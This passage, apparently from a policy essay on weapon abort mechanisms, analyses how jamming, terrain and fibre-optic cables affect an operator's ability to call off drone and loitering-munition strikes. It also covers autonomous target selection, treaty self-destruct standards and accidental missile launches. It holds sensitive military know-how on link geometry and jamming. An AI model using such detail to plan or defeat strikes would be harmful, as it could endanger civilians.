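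The argument fails if the second target is chosen in a hurry. With a 10 percent chance of a mistake, attacking it has an average value of about −0.2, which is worse than dumping the missile. The commander may not notice this, because having a weapon already in the air creates pressure to use it. Fuel is running down, the missile cost millions, and the screen shows which targets are still within reach. At Grdelica, the crew attacked the bridge again with a second bomb even though they had time to go home. A Switchblade operator who recommits after a wave-off with three minutes of battery left is under even more pressure.

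Both effects are surely real, and no public data show which is larger. The worry about hurriedly chosen targets seems stronger for weapons in current use, because militaries buy retargeting to hit things that appear suddenly. In its own descriptions, the Navy writes about emerging targets and doesn't mention sparing the first target.

Planners could get most of the benefit without the danger by choosing the second target before launch. They could also use one of the Tomahawk's 15 stored target slots for a stretch of open water, so that a controller with doubts and no time to resolve them always has somewhere harmless to send the missile.

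## What jamming and link loss do to an abort

If an order to redirect a Tomahawk doesn't get through, the controller usually has time to send it again. The operator of a small munition in its dive has only a second or two, and in Ukraine the radio link has often failed by then. Hills block the signal, distance weakens it, and both armies jam it by transmitting radio noise to drown it out. The operator's wave-off control may then work perfectly but be unable to get the command to the munition.

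### Video down, commands up

An abort needs two working links, one to send video down to the operator and one to send commands up to the munition. The small attack drones common in Ukraine use separate channels for video and commands, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025), so one link can fail while the other still works.

If only the command path fails, the operator can still see the target but can't abort the attack. For example, if a woman steps out beside the target truck, the operator can pull back on the joystick, but the munition will fly on. Ukrainska Pravda reproduces footage from a Russian drone under jamming, with an on-screen message that the connection to the remote control has been lost. The video was evidently still coming through.

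If the video fails but the command link still works, the operator can stop the strike but can no longer see whether they should. A crew can prepare for this with a simple rule, such as always waving off when the video is lost. The rule works only if the operator notices the loss. Static is obvious, but a frozen image of an empty street looks much like live video of one, and the operator has little time to tell the difference during a dive.

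The video path also has to work for longer than the command path, because the operator needs several seconds of video to notice a bystander and decide, while the command only has to arrive once. The autopilot flies the pull-out, so the munition would still climb away if the link failed just after the command arrived.

Sending the command repeatedly helps if the link is patchy. If the link loses half of all messages at random and the control unit sends the wave-off ten times in a second, the chance of losing all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. Repetition doesn't help if the munition is behind a hill that blocks every message.

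### Why the link is weakest near the ground

Radio signals that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. Over flat ground, two antennas at heights h1 and h2, in metres, can reach each other at a distance of up to about

range in kilometres = 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

The factor of 4.12 accounts for the atmosphere bending the signal slightly downwards. If the operator's antenna is two metres high, the range is 47 kilometres when the munition is at 100 metres, 28 kilometres at 30 metres and 15 kilometres at five metres. The link's range therefore shrinks as the munition dives, when the operator most needs the picture.

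On a flat plain, this link loss would rarely matter to the crews who fly most of the attack drones in Ukraine. They usually use first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap quadcopters with an explosive charge that an operator wearing video goggles flies into the target. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who served on a Ukrainian drone team, puts the operator up to ten kilometres from the drone in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. At that distance, by the flat-ground formula, the link would last until the drone was about one metre up. Small Wars Journal (2026) puts crews 10 to 15 kilometres behind their own front line, so a target beyond the line might be 20 kilometres away, and the link would fail at about 12 metres.

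Hills, buildings and trees are the main problem for the link. Jajcay reports that drones start to lose connection as they near the ground, and that some targets are out of reach because they are behind a hill or a tall building.

Similar triangles give the height at which this happens. Suppose the operator is a distance D from the target with an antenna of height a, and an obstacle of height H stands a distance x short of the target. The operator's line of sight passes over the target at a height of

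a + (H − a) × D/(D − x)

and a munition below that height is out of contact. The table applies this to an operator ten kilometres from the target with a two-metre antenna. It assumes a munition diving at the Switchblade 300's top speed.

| Obstacle | Link fails below about | Time to impact, 45° dive | Time to impact, 20° dive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat ground) | 1 m | Under 0.1 s | Under 0.1 s |
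| 20 m trees, 200 m short of the target | 20 m | 0.6 s | 1.3 s |
| 100 m hill, 1 km short of the target | 110 m | 3.5 s | 7.0 s |

The operator can abort until the cutoff or the loss of the link, whichever comes first. The Switchblade's cutoff is about four seconds before impact, so the trees do not shorten the time its operator has to abort. Even behind the hill, a munition in a steep dive loses the link only after the cutoff.

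A shallow dive behind the hill is much worse, because the link fails seven seconds before impact, with the munition still 315 metres from the target. If a missile only just met the Army's daytime requirement, to show a recognisable person at 250 metres, its link would fail before the operator could recognise anyone during the dive. The operator would have to rely on what they saw while the missile was circling. In hilly country, the steepest attack angle that AeroVironment advertises should keep the abort available longest.

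The formula treats the link as either working or dead. Real signals bend slightly round the edges of obstacles and fade gradually, so an operator would probably see the picture get worse before it disappeared. A second drone, hovering higher up between the operator and the weapon, can also relay the signal past the hill. Jajcay lists relays among the likely improvements.

### Losses in Ukraine

Jajcay recorded his team's results during six months in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. The drone hit its target and exploded on 43 percent of sorties. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. About three percent failed because friendly forces switched on jammers without warning, and at least three percent because of interference from other drones. On roughly ten percent, the drone hit the target but the warhead did not go off.

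Taken together, jamming and interference ended about 37 percent of the team's sorties, which is nearly two thirds of all its failures.

The count comes from one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting, and Jajcay doesn't say how many sorties it covers. It also leaves out missions the team refused to fly because it expected jamming, bad weather or technical trouble. If those missions are included, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent. But his commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the losses.

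The count doesn't include how far each drone was from its target when the link failed, which would be the most useful number for understanding aborts. A drone that loses its link on the way out and falls into a field probably harms nobody, but one that loses it in the final approach may carry on towards the target with nobody in control.

Some of the interference came from the operators' own side. According to Jajcay, Ukrainian infantry who heard a drone sometimes switched on a portable jammer without checking whose drone it was. Jamming a friendly drone during its attack run also prevents its operator from steering it away.

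Jajcay recommends that NATO armies buy munitions like the Switchblade instead of FPV drones, partly because he considers them more resistant to interference. He gives no figures for that comparison. Hills can still block the signal of a radio that resists interference better.

### Fibre-optic drones

Both armies now fly some drones on fibre-optic cables, which unwind behind the drones and carry video and commands. Jammers have no effect on the cables, and they don't need a line of sight. The operator can keep a clear picture until impact, and so in principle has the longest possible time to notice a bystander and steer away.

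But the cable makes it much harder to make a second pass. Jajcay, who did not fly these drones himself, says they can't really circle a target or double back over their route, because the cable may tangle and the operator may lose control. An operator can still abort the attack by steering into an empty field, but a wave-off, in which the drone climbs away and circles for another look, could break the link needed for a later abort.

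An operator with doubts may be able to land the drone instead. Crews already use these drones in ambushes, landing one beside a road and waiting several hours for a vehicle to pass. A drone on the ground could give its operator much more time to identify a vehicle than one in a dive, but if the cable breaks or the battery runs out, it leaves an explosive charge at the roadside.

The cable can break in flight too. A company commander in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025), says that other drones can sever a cable by crossing it, and that most systems now carry a backup radio. Once the radio takes over, jamming and hills can again disrupt the link.

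Fibre-optic drones make up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front, an official of Ukraine's 69th centre told Ukrainska Pravda (*Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026), though the share varies a lot from place to place. Price is one reason the share is so low. The Kyiv Independent reported in May 2026 that the price of a 50-kilometre spool of fibre-optic cable had risen from about $300 to about $2,500, seven times the price of a complete cheap radio-controlled drone. Russia relies on cable far more than Ukraine does, so the increase hurts it more.

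### What the weapon does when the link fails

When the link fails, the weapon does whatever its designers or crew arranged beforehand. FPV drones have few options. According to Jajcay, the Ukrainian ones have no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, and they can't really hover or linger, so they cannot circle or find their way home. They usually crash. A loitering munition with an autopilot can do more, but every option carries some risk.

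| Behaviour on link loss | Risk to civilians | Risk to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the chosen target | Nobody can respond if someone walks in | Low, if the target stays put |
| Circle and wait | Low, unless it later attacks on an old approval | The target leaves or the battery runs out |
| Return | A warhead flies back over people on the way | The attack fails, but the weapon may survive |
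| Destroy itself | Fragments fall wherever it happens to be | The attack fails and the weapon is gone |
| Choose a target itself | Software may pick a civilian vehicle, and nobody can stop it | It may hit something, including friendly forces |

Returning also requires a way to navigate. Satellite positioning may be unavailable in the same places as the data link, since jamming of both is widespread in Ukraine.

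How dangerous it is to continue depends mostly on how long ago the operator last saw the target. Suppose that people wander into the danger area at random, on average once every two minutes. The chance that somebody arrives within t seconds is then

1 − e^(−t/120)

The chance that somebody will be at the target is about 4 percent if the link fails five seconds before impact, and 39 percent if it fails a minute before. If a munition circles for five minutes without contact and then attacks on the old approval, the chance is 92 percent. On a remote track where somebody passes once an hour, the chance after the same five minutes is only 8 percent.

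This makes circling the best choice early in a flight, provided that the munition needs fresh approval once contact returns. Continuing is easier to defend in the last few seconds of a dive, because little is likely to change and breaking off sends an armed aircraft climbing over the area with nobody watching. Designers could combine the two by letting an approval expire, so that a munition completes its attack if it loses the link within, say, five seconds of impact and otherwise pulls out and circles.

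Armies have a strong reason to resist making munitions abort when they lose their link, because this would let a defender stop any attack by jamming the link. If the munition continues instead, jamming doesn't stop the strike but does prevent the operator from aborting it. A bystander may then be in more danger near a truck protected by a jammer than near an undefended one. An army that loses a third of its drones to jamming will nearly always choose to have them continue.

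Letting the weapon pick its own target is a different kind of step, because no person has approved what it hits. US rules on autonomy in weapons specifically address lost communications.

### Locking on to a target

Onboard target lock is software that keeps a weapon on a chosen target without further commands. The operator marks the target in the video, and the software follows it from frame to frame and steers the weapon towards it, even if the link goes down.

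Jajcay describes a cruder method used by FPV operators without a lock. They climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia carries it there after the signal fades. This is inaccurate, especially against something as small as a doorway, and hopeless against a moving vehicle, since one travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 25 metres in three seconds. A lock could correct much of that error, which should reduce the danger to people nearby as well as help the attacker.

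While the link works, operators of the Harop, the Mini Harpy and both Switchblades can still abort after lock-on, up to each weapon's cutoff. The original Harpy never had an operator veto.

A munition locked onto its target stays accurate after the link fails, but nobody can control it. The only protection would then be on board, such as AeroVironment's patented check for abrupt changes in the image. Yet armies in Ukraine want target locks largely because they expect the link to fail.

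FPV drones with automatic guidance are the least certain case, and armies use them far more than any of these munitions. Ukrainska Pravda reports that some radio-controlled drones have "automatic target acquisition even after losing communication". This could mean that a drone keeps tracking a vehicle its operator had already marked, or that it finds a vehicle after the operator has lost contact, in which case nobody has looked at that vehicle.

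Most of the evidence supports the milder reading. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI in Ukrainian weapons as partial, used for tasks such as following a target and flying the last stretch. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, weapons makers use autonomy mainly for terminal guidance, avoiding collisions and flying through jamming, and rarely for choosing targets. But CSIS notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military uses "autonomous" for any uncrewed system, so the word in a Ukrainian announcement is weak evidence of who chose the target.

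### The Swedish demonstration

In January 2026, a drone chose and struck a target at a test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, with no human input during the mission. The flight was part of ALMA, a programme run by BAE Systems Bofors, and used software from the Swedish firm Scaleout Systems. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

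People set the mission's limits beforehand and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by to take over but never did, and the drone stayed connected to the ground throughout. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* gives about 200 seconds for the search and less than 320 seconds for the whole mission.

So the pilot had up to two minutes between the end of the search and the end of the mission, with a working link and an empty range below. A wartime operator under jamming would not have such good conditions for an abort. The pilot could also stop the attack only until the release, because a charge dropped from 50 metres takes about three seconds to reach the ground and nobody can steer it.

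Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains the software in more detail, using an "arctic strike demonstration" at Karlskoga that Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. The software recognises vehicles in the video, estimates their positions and gives each a score. The drone pursues the vehicle with the highest current score, and can switch without human approval if a more valuable target comes into view.

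An operator who approved the original vehicle and then lost contact might be wrong about what the drone was attacking. An operator who regained contact a few seconds before impact would have to identify a new vehicle and judge whether anyone was standing near it.

The drone also keeps going when it loses sight of its target. It flies to the target's last known position, searches, and resumes the pursuit once it recognises the target with enough confidence. This is a sensible way to handle an enemy who hides behind trees, but the software then has to distinguish the original vehicle from any similar one that has arrived in the meantime, with no person to check.

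Scaleout describes a drone that stores its detections when it loses its radio link and sends them when contact returns. Those records would help investigators reconstruct a bad strike, but the account describes no way for an operator to prevent one while the link is down.

Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises the ALMA flight as autonomy that doesn't depend on continuous radio links. The flight supports this claim for finding and striking a vehicle. None of the published accounts mentions a harder test, in which the link is cut and a civilian car or a person on foot then moves towards the target. According to TechRadar, BAE Systems Bofors' release about the event doesn't mention the strike.

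### Autonomy or a better link

The best argument for onboard autonomy is that jamming already cuts operators off from their weapons. When a jammer brings down nearly a third of a team's drones, the choice is often between a weapon that finishes the attack by itself and one that crashes. Horowitz, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, names greater autonomy as one of the innovations behind Ukraine's recent success. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, argues in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that engineers should expect battlefield systems to lose contact and design for it.

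Autonomy could also save operators' lives. Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, hunts Ukrainian drone crews behind the front, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to remove drone operators from the battlefield. He first wants them to control drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect the crews and keep the link, and he aims for full autonomy later.

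Supporters of autonomy also point out that a person with a working link may not be exercising much judgement. A veto does little if a tired analyst approves every target on the screen. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week from video for people to check, which is about one every 50 seconds, day and night.

This last argument is true, but it is a reason for an army to train more people or show them fewer targets. Removing a tired analyst lets through any errors that person would still have caught.

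The case for keeping a link depends on how often the software will be wrong, and Scaleout itself provides some evidence. It says that arctic conditions, camouflage and unfamiliar types of target degrade its models over time, and that low contrast and heavy fog challenged them in the Swedish test. Retraining helps after a mistake, but during the attack only someone watching the video can notice that the software has identified a bakery van as a command vehicle, and they need a working command path to call off the attack.

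Bode and Watts want states to treat real-time human assessment of each target as a "firewall" and to strengthen it. They also call for limits on how long and over how large an area weapons with automated targeting may operate, and oppose using autonomous loitering munitions in populated areas. The time and area limits still work under jamming because a munition can apply them with an onboard clock and map, whereas an operator needs the link to veto a strike.

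The choice is easier for weapons that attack other drones. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each one, because in a mass attack approvals would come too late and more people would die. Its targets have nobody on board, though wreckage can still fall on a town. But it could mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone. American crews made similar mistakes in 2003 and 2024, when they shot down their own side's aircraft, and without a working link nobody could correct the interceptor's mistake.

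If the link to a weapon attacking a ground target fails only seconds before impact, letting the weapon stay locked on to a vehicle a person has just approved and finish the attack seems a reasonable trade-off for working under jamming. Letting software select the vehicle itself after losing contact is much harder to justify anywhere near civilians.

Some Ukrainian drones fall between these two. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on small swarms running software from the American start-up Swarmer. A person sets the target, and the drones then decide among themselves which attacks first and when. One Ukrainian unit has used the software more than 100 times. An abort command has to reach every drone in the group, or at least the one about to strike, and the operator may not know which one that is.

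*Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (BAE Systems, 2026) opens with a scenario that uses the opposite design. A team of drones finds a target, works out a route and selects the best aircraft for the strike, then waits for a person to decide. Under jamming, that wait would last until the link came back or the drones had to land. A Harop can fly for nine hours and could often wait that long, but a Switchblade 300 can fly for only 15 minutes, including the flight out.

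## Weapons that destroy or disable themselves

A munition that permanently loses the link to its operator usually comes down with its explosive charge still on board. Only a mechanism inside the weapon can then keep it from killing whoever finds it. Some mechanisms blow the weapon up, and others leave it intact but unable to explode as designed. Large missiles can also do harm after a mistaken launch, and most have no mechanism that lets a person destroy them in flight.

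### How a fuze arms and becomes safe again

A fuze arms in flight, when its barrier moves aside or its circuit charges to firing voltage. Some fuzes can become safe again, as a munition's fuze should after a wave-off. In an electronic fuze, the voltage has to drain away first. If it halves every five seconds, it falls to about one four-thousandth of its starting value after a minute.

An armed fuze can also self-destruct, automatically firing the warhead with no target nearby, or its battery can run down until it can't fire. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a treaty on landmines and booby traps, calls running down this way "self-deactivating" and requires the loss of power to be irreversible. Its definition of self-neutralization, in which a mechanism makes the munition inoperable, doesn't say "irreversible", so a neutralized mine could in principle become live again.

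A flat battery reduces the danger only if the fuze needs a battery to fire. A fuze with a mechanical firing pin can stay dangerous for decades, which is why German building crews still call in bomb disposal teams when they find bombs from the Second World War.

Only self-destruction gets rid of the explosive. A deactivated munition still contains its charge, which may go off in a fire. Nobody can tell from the outside whether its battery is flat, so clearance teams have to treat it as live.

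### What sets the mechanism off

| Trigger | What the weapon has to detect | What it leaves on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Time since launch or arming | Fragments wherever it happens to be |
| Low battery | Falling voltage | Fragments, or an intact munition if the trigger comes too late |
| Target missed | That it has passed the target or finished its run | Fragments just beyond the target, or a torpedo on the seabed |
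| No target found | The end of a search without a match | Fragments across the search area |
| Boundary crossed | Its own position | Fragments near the boundary |
| Link lost | No signal for a set time | Fragments wherever the link failed |

The table applies only if the weapon destroys itself. A weapon that merely makes itself safe, or whose self-destruct mechanism fails, leaves an intact charge in the same place.

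The timer is the most robust trigger, because it needs only a clock. The low-battery trigger depends on the battery it monitors, so the designer has to reserve enough power to fire the detonator. The boundary trigger needs an accurate position, which the weapon may not have when satellite positioning is jammed. The link-loss trigger lets a jammer destroy the weapon, possibly above friendly troops.

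Designers can combine triggers. If a timer and a low-battery circuit each fail independently one time in 20, both will fail only one time in 400. But if both set off the same detonator and it is faulty, neither will work. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) partly addresses this by defining a self-destruct mechanism as additional to the weapon's main means of setting itself off. The definition in the 1996 landmine treaty has no such requirement.

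### Sea mines, torpedoes and landmines

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 made some of these triggers a legal requirement. It allows drifting contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour of leaving the minelayer's control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so once they miss.

The one-hour limit means that in a current of four kilometres an hour, a mine can drift no more than four kilometres while it is still dangerous. The hour starts when control ends, much as a link-loss timer does on a modern munition. A Switchblade 300 at cruising speed would cover four kilometres in under two and a half minutes, so a useful time limit for a loitering munition would have to be much shorter.

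The convention sets no permitted failure rate, so read literally it allows no failures. In practice it was far looser, because states whose mines didn't meet the standard only had to convert them "as soon as possible", and the rules applied in a war only if every belligerent had joined the convention. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the convention's history, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since. The convention also covers only contact mines, not modern mines that react to a passing ship without touching it. The article still concludes that the convention influenced customary law on sea mines.

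Under the 1996 landmine treaty, no more than 10 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a battery or similar part that runs out, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

Together, these limits allow a self-destruct mechanism that fails fairly often but require a very reliable backup. If 10 percent of the mines fail to self-destruct, the backup can fail on at most one in 100 of those, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Batteries work well as the backup because a battery that dies early prevents the mine from self-destructing but also disables it.

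If an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just comply, 1,000 are still in the ground after 30 days. After 120 days, ten of those can still kill somebody who steps on them, and the other 990 no longer work as mines but still contain explosive. A clearance team has to find all 1,000 because it can't tell which ten still work.

Proving compliance with such a low limit is also expensive. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one mine in 1,000 still works, a maker would have to test about 3,000 without finding one that does.

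The treaty let states postpone these limits for up to nine years for mines they had already made. It requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to self-destruct or self-neutralize, with a battery-type backup, only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentages for them.

### The cluster munition exemption

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Submunitions that fail to explode become, in effect, landmines. The 2008 convention bans these weapons but exempts any weapon that meets all five of its conditions:

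- it contains fewer than ten submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The last two conditions require a maker to fit the devices, but there is no limit on how often they may fail.

The United States has not joined the convention and took the opposite approach. Its 2008 policy allows exports of cluster munitions only if they leave no more than 1 percent unexploded "after arming". To show 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, a maker needs about 300 trials without a failure, a tenth as many as the landmine limit would require.

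| Standard | Weapon | What it requires | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII (1907) | Drifting contact mines | Harmless within an hour of control ending | No figure |
| Hague Convention VIII (1907) | Torpedoes | Harmless after a miss | No figure |
| Amended landmine treaty (1996) | Scattered anti-personnel mines | Self-destruction within 30 days, and a backup by 120 days | 10%, then 0.1% |
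| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Exempt weapons | Electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation | No figure |
| US export policy (2008) | Cluster munitions | Few unexploded submunitions after arming | 1% |

### The Sensor Fuzed Weapon in Yemen

The American company Textron built the CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a cluster bomb, to leave no unexploded submunitions behind. Each bomb releases ten canisters, and each canister releases four submunitions called skeets, which look for an armoured vehicle and fire a jet of metal down at it. With 40 skeets per bomb, the weapon is far outside the convention's exemption. In an information sheet quoted by Truthout, Textron claims that the weapon has two redundant self-destruct modes and a timed self-deactivation, "leaving a clean battlefield". In 2011 the Pentagon agency that handles arms sales abroad described the skeet as the only submunition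 that complied with the 1 percent rule.

A Saudi-led coalition then used the weapon in Yemen. Human Rights Watch (2016) documented at least six airstrikes with it, and for three of them found evidence of canisters on the ground with skeets still attached.

The most detailed evidence comes from a cement factory's quarry in Amran, which the coalition bombed on 15 February 2016. Workers photographed nine unexploded skeets: four attached to one canister, two attached to each of two others, and one loose. For nine failures to be no more than 1 percent of the skeets dropped, the coalition would have had to drop at least 23 of these bombs on the quarry, at about $360,000 each. Human Rights Watch doesn't give the number of bombs, but it describes the remains of only one casing.

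Human Rights Watch campaigns against cluster munitions, and investigators on the ground find the skeets that failed, not the ones that worked, so the photographs can't establish an overall failure rate. But they show that canisters failed in a way the brochure's account of layered safety features doesn't cover.

That failure came before any of the safety features could act. A skeet that never leaves its canister has probably never armed, so its self-destruct timer may never have started. All the safety features depended on the skeets' release, and one failed release could disable four skeets at once. Textron could have tested hundreds of released skeets without finding this problem.

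The American rule might not count a skeet stuck in its canister as a failure, because the 1 percent limit applies to what happens "after arming". The canister would still be dangerous to a farmer who found it.

The loose skeet is a better test of the safety features. Its self-destruct evidently failed, but its battery may have died as designed; a photograph can't show whether it did.

Human Rights Watch found no sign of armoured vehicles at any of the strikes it documented. A skeet with no vehicle to attack should end its flight by destroying itself, so the coalition was relying on a backup feature, the self-destruct, as the normal outcome.

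### Duds among drones in Ukraine

None of the limits in the table covers loitering munitions or FPV drones, which don't scatter submunitions and aren't set off by their victims. There is little field evidence on how often these weapons fail to explode. The best figure comes from Jajcay's count of his drone team's sorties in the Donbas, in which nearly one in five of the drones that reached a target was a dud.

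The team lost more than a third of its drones to jamming or interference, and Jajcay doesn't say how many of those exploded on hitting the ground. If none did, the team left an unexploded charge behind on almost half its sorties. Even if most did, the share of sorties that left one would be many times the dud rate the United States allows for the cluster bombs it exports.

FPV drones carry cheap, often improvised warheads, and a factory-built munition with a proper fuze should perform better. Ukraine has received many hundreds of Switchblade 300s, according to Parsch, and their operators can destroy them in flight, as the US Army requires. But jamming can cut the link that carries this command, so a munition that has lost contact needs its own trigger.

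### The Snark, 5 December 1956

Command destruct is the usual safeguard when engineers test large missiles. A range safety officer watches the flight and, if the missile strays, sends a signal that sets off explosives on board.

The Snark was a jet-powered American intercontinental cruise missile. According to We Are The Mighty, the Air Force launched one from Florida on 5 December 1956 to fly to Puerto Rico and back, but it stopped responding to signals. The destruct command also failed, and fighters sent to shoot the missile down couldn't catch it.

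Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* adds a story technicians told a visitor soon afterwards, in which four of them marched around the safety console in a line, each stopping to try the destruct signal. The missile was last seen off Venezuela, heading for the Amazon. A farmer in Brazil reportedly found it in the early 1980s, but the magazine could not establish where it had come down.

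Repeating a command helps when a link drops messages at random, but the fault may well have been in the Snark itself, in which case repetition would not have helped. Engineers can guard against this by designing a missile to end its own flight unless it keeps receiving a signal that all is well. A Snark built this way would probably have come down in the Atlantic. The design would be hard to accept in wartime, since any break in the signal would destroy a working missile.

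### The Hsiung Feng III, 1 July 2016

Taiwan had a self-destruct device for its Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missile but had not installed it. On 1 July 2016, a corvette in harbour at Kaohsiung was preparing for an exercise. A petty officer had the crew connect four missiles to the firing system, although the ship had only two of the simulators that block a real launch. He switched two missiles to combat mode and left a subordinate alone in the operations room.

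Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016) reports that a subordinate entered target coordinates and then continued to the firing order for both missiles. A simulator stopped one, but the other flew about 40 nautical miles and hit a Taiwanese fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three crewmen.

People soon asked why the crew hadn't destroyed the missile. Taipei Times' *Ministry seeks to debunk missile launch conspiracies* (2016) reports the defence ministry's explanation that the navy installs the self-destruct mechanism only for formal military exercises, and that this was a "test of training results". The distinction was reasonable in principle, since no launch was planned that morning.

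Even if the device had been fitted, someone would have had to use it in under two minutes, the time the missile would have taken to cover the distance at twice the speed of sound. The only person in the operations room was the man who had just launched it by mistake.

The warhead didn't go off. The ministry said the boat was too light for the impact to detonate it, although DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016), a report from the first day, had mentioned an explosion. The failure to detonate probably saved the other three men, but it also meant that two corvettes, four speedboats and two helicopters had to search the sea for the remains of the missile.

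### The BrahMos, 9 March 2022

Six years later, India accidentally launched a missile into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements and concludes that the missile was very likely a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia.

Pakistan's air force detected the missile over India at 18:43:43 local time. It crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29, after flying 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no live warhead. The crash damaged property but hurt nobody.

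Sources disagree about whether anyone could have stopped the missile. The Federation of American Scientists writes that the BrahMos "does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism", so there was no way to abort. Frank O'Donnell, a specialist in South Asian nuclear risks, told South Asian Voices (2022) that the test managers would have had the option to order the missile to destroy itself, and had more than enough time to do so within a minute of launch.

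O'Donnell is probably right about the time. Indian officials put the launch site nearly 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first detected the missile. At the speed Pakistan reported, between two and a half and three times the speed of sound, the missile would have covered that distance in three or four minutes, in addition to the three minutes before it reached the border.

He is probably wrong about the option, because he was reasoning from test launches, where a range safety officer stands ready, and this was not a test launch. India's first statement, in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, described routine maintenance. Kadidal (2022) reports that an air force inquiry later blamed three officers who had departed from procedure, and that the air force dismissed them. Negi (2024), in *What Caused Accidental Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan?*,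 adds that the air force told the Delhi High Court the missile's combat connectors had stayed plugged into a junction box. A missile in that state is set up for combat rather than for a test range.

In *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022), Pakistan's Press Information Department asked whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had failed. India's account of the loose procedures and the connectors doesn't answer this.

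A boundary trigger might have ended the flight before the border without anyone's help. But the missile has to cross that border in wartime, so a crew would have to load the limit in peacetime and remove it for a real attack. The debris would also have landed on Indian territory, and several airliners were close to the missile's path.

The mistake was dangerous because Pakistan might have concluded that it was under attack. Pakistan put front-line bases on alert and grounded aircraft for nearly six hours, while India neither used the military hotline nor said anything in public for two days. The Indian government later told the court that the misfire could have led to a "warlike situation", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

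### Why combat missiles carry no destruct command

Some missiles carry a destruct function, including the SM-3 interceptor that destroyed itself in the Navy's 2017 test. The case for including one is easy to make because the SM-3 may share airspace with friendly aircraft. Militaries have mostly decided against destruct functions for missiles aimed at distant enemies.

Cost is part of the reason. Every missile would need a receiver and a way to destroy itself, and someone with the authority to end the flight would have to track each launch. Test ranges employ people to do this, but a convoy on an Indian road or a corvette tied up in harbour doesn't have them.

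Militaries also worry that the device might go off by mistake, but this is a weak argument on its own. If a destruct mechanism wrongly destroyed one missile in 1,000, a country that fired 500 in a war would lose half a missile on average, far less than it would lose to ordinary engine and guidance failures.

Enemy use is the more serious fear, because an enemy who learned how to trigger the device might destroy many missiles at once. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser on Strategic Air Command, which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles. The command had destruct mechanisms on missiles in flight tests but refused to put these mechanisms on operational missiles, for fear that the Soviet Union would find a way to trigger them all. General Thomas Power, who led the command, objected that a recall or self-destruct device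 would let someone with inside knowledge turn the weapons into duds.

Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that engineers could make such a system secure, and urged the United States and the Soviet Union to study it. He pointed out that in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, each country had promised to make "every effort" to render harmless or destroy a weapon launched without authority, and that they had no other way to keep this promise. Nearly 20 years later, the United States had built nothing that could do this to a missile in flight, and Frankel found no official study of the idea in military and contractors' archives.

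He also thought the priorities were wrong. Looking back at the Cold War, many people would say that an unauthorized launch was about as likely as an authorized one, yet governments spent almost nothing on preventing unauthorized launches.

In his system, sensors would detect every launch and report it to a control centre. Only people with the authority to order a launch could order the missile's destruction. A satellite would relay the signal, and the warheads would be destroyed in space, well before they re-entered the atmosphere. Cruise missiles take hours to arrive, so a controller could instead send them to an empty stretch of ocean or the North Pole.

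Frankel saw that disarming the warhead would not be enough, because the country in the missile's path would still see the missile coming on radar and might retaliate. The destruction therefore has to be visible to that country, and a message giving the missile's time and position has to arrive with it. India's silence in 2022 suggests how easily a country could fail to send that message.

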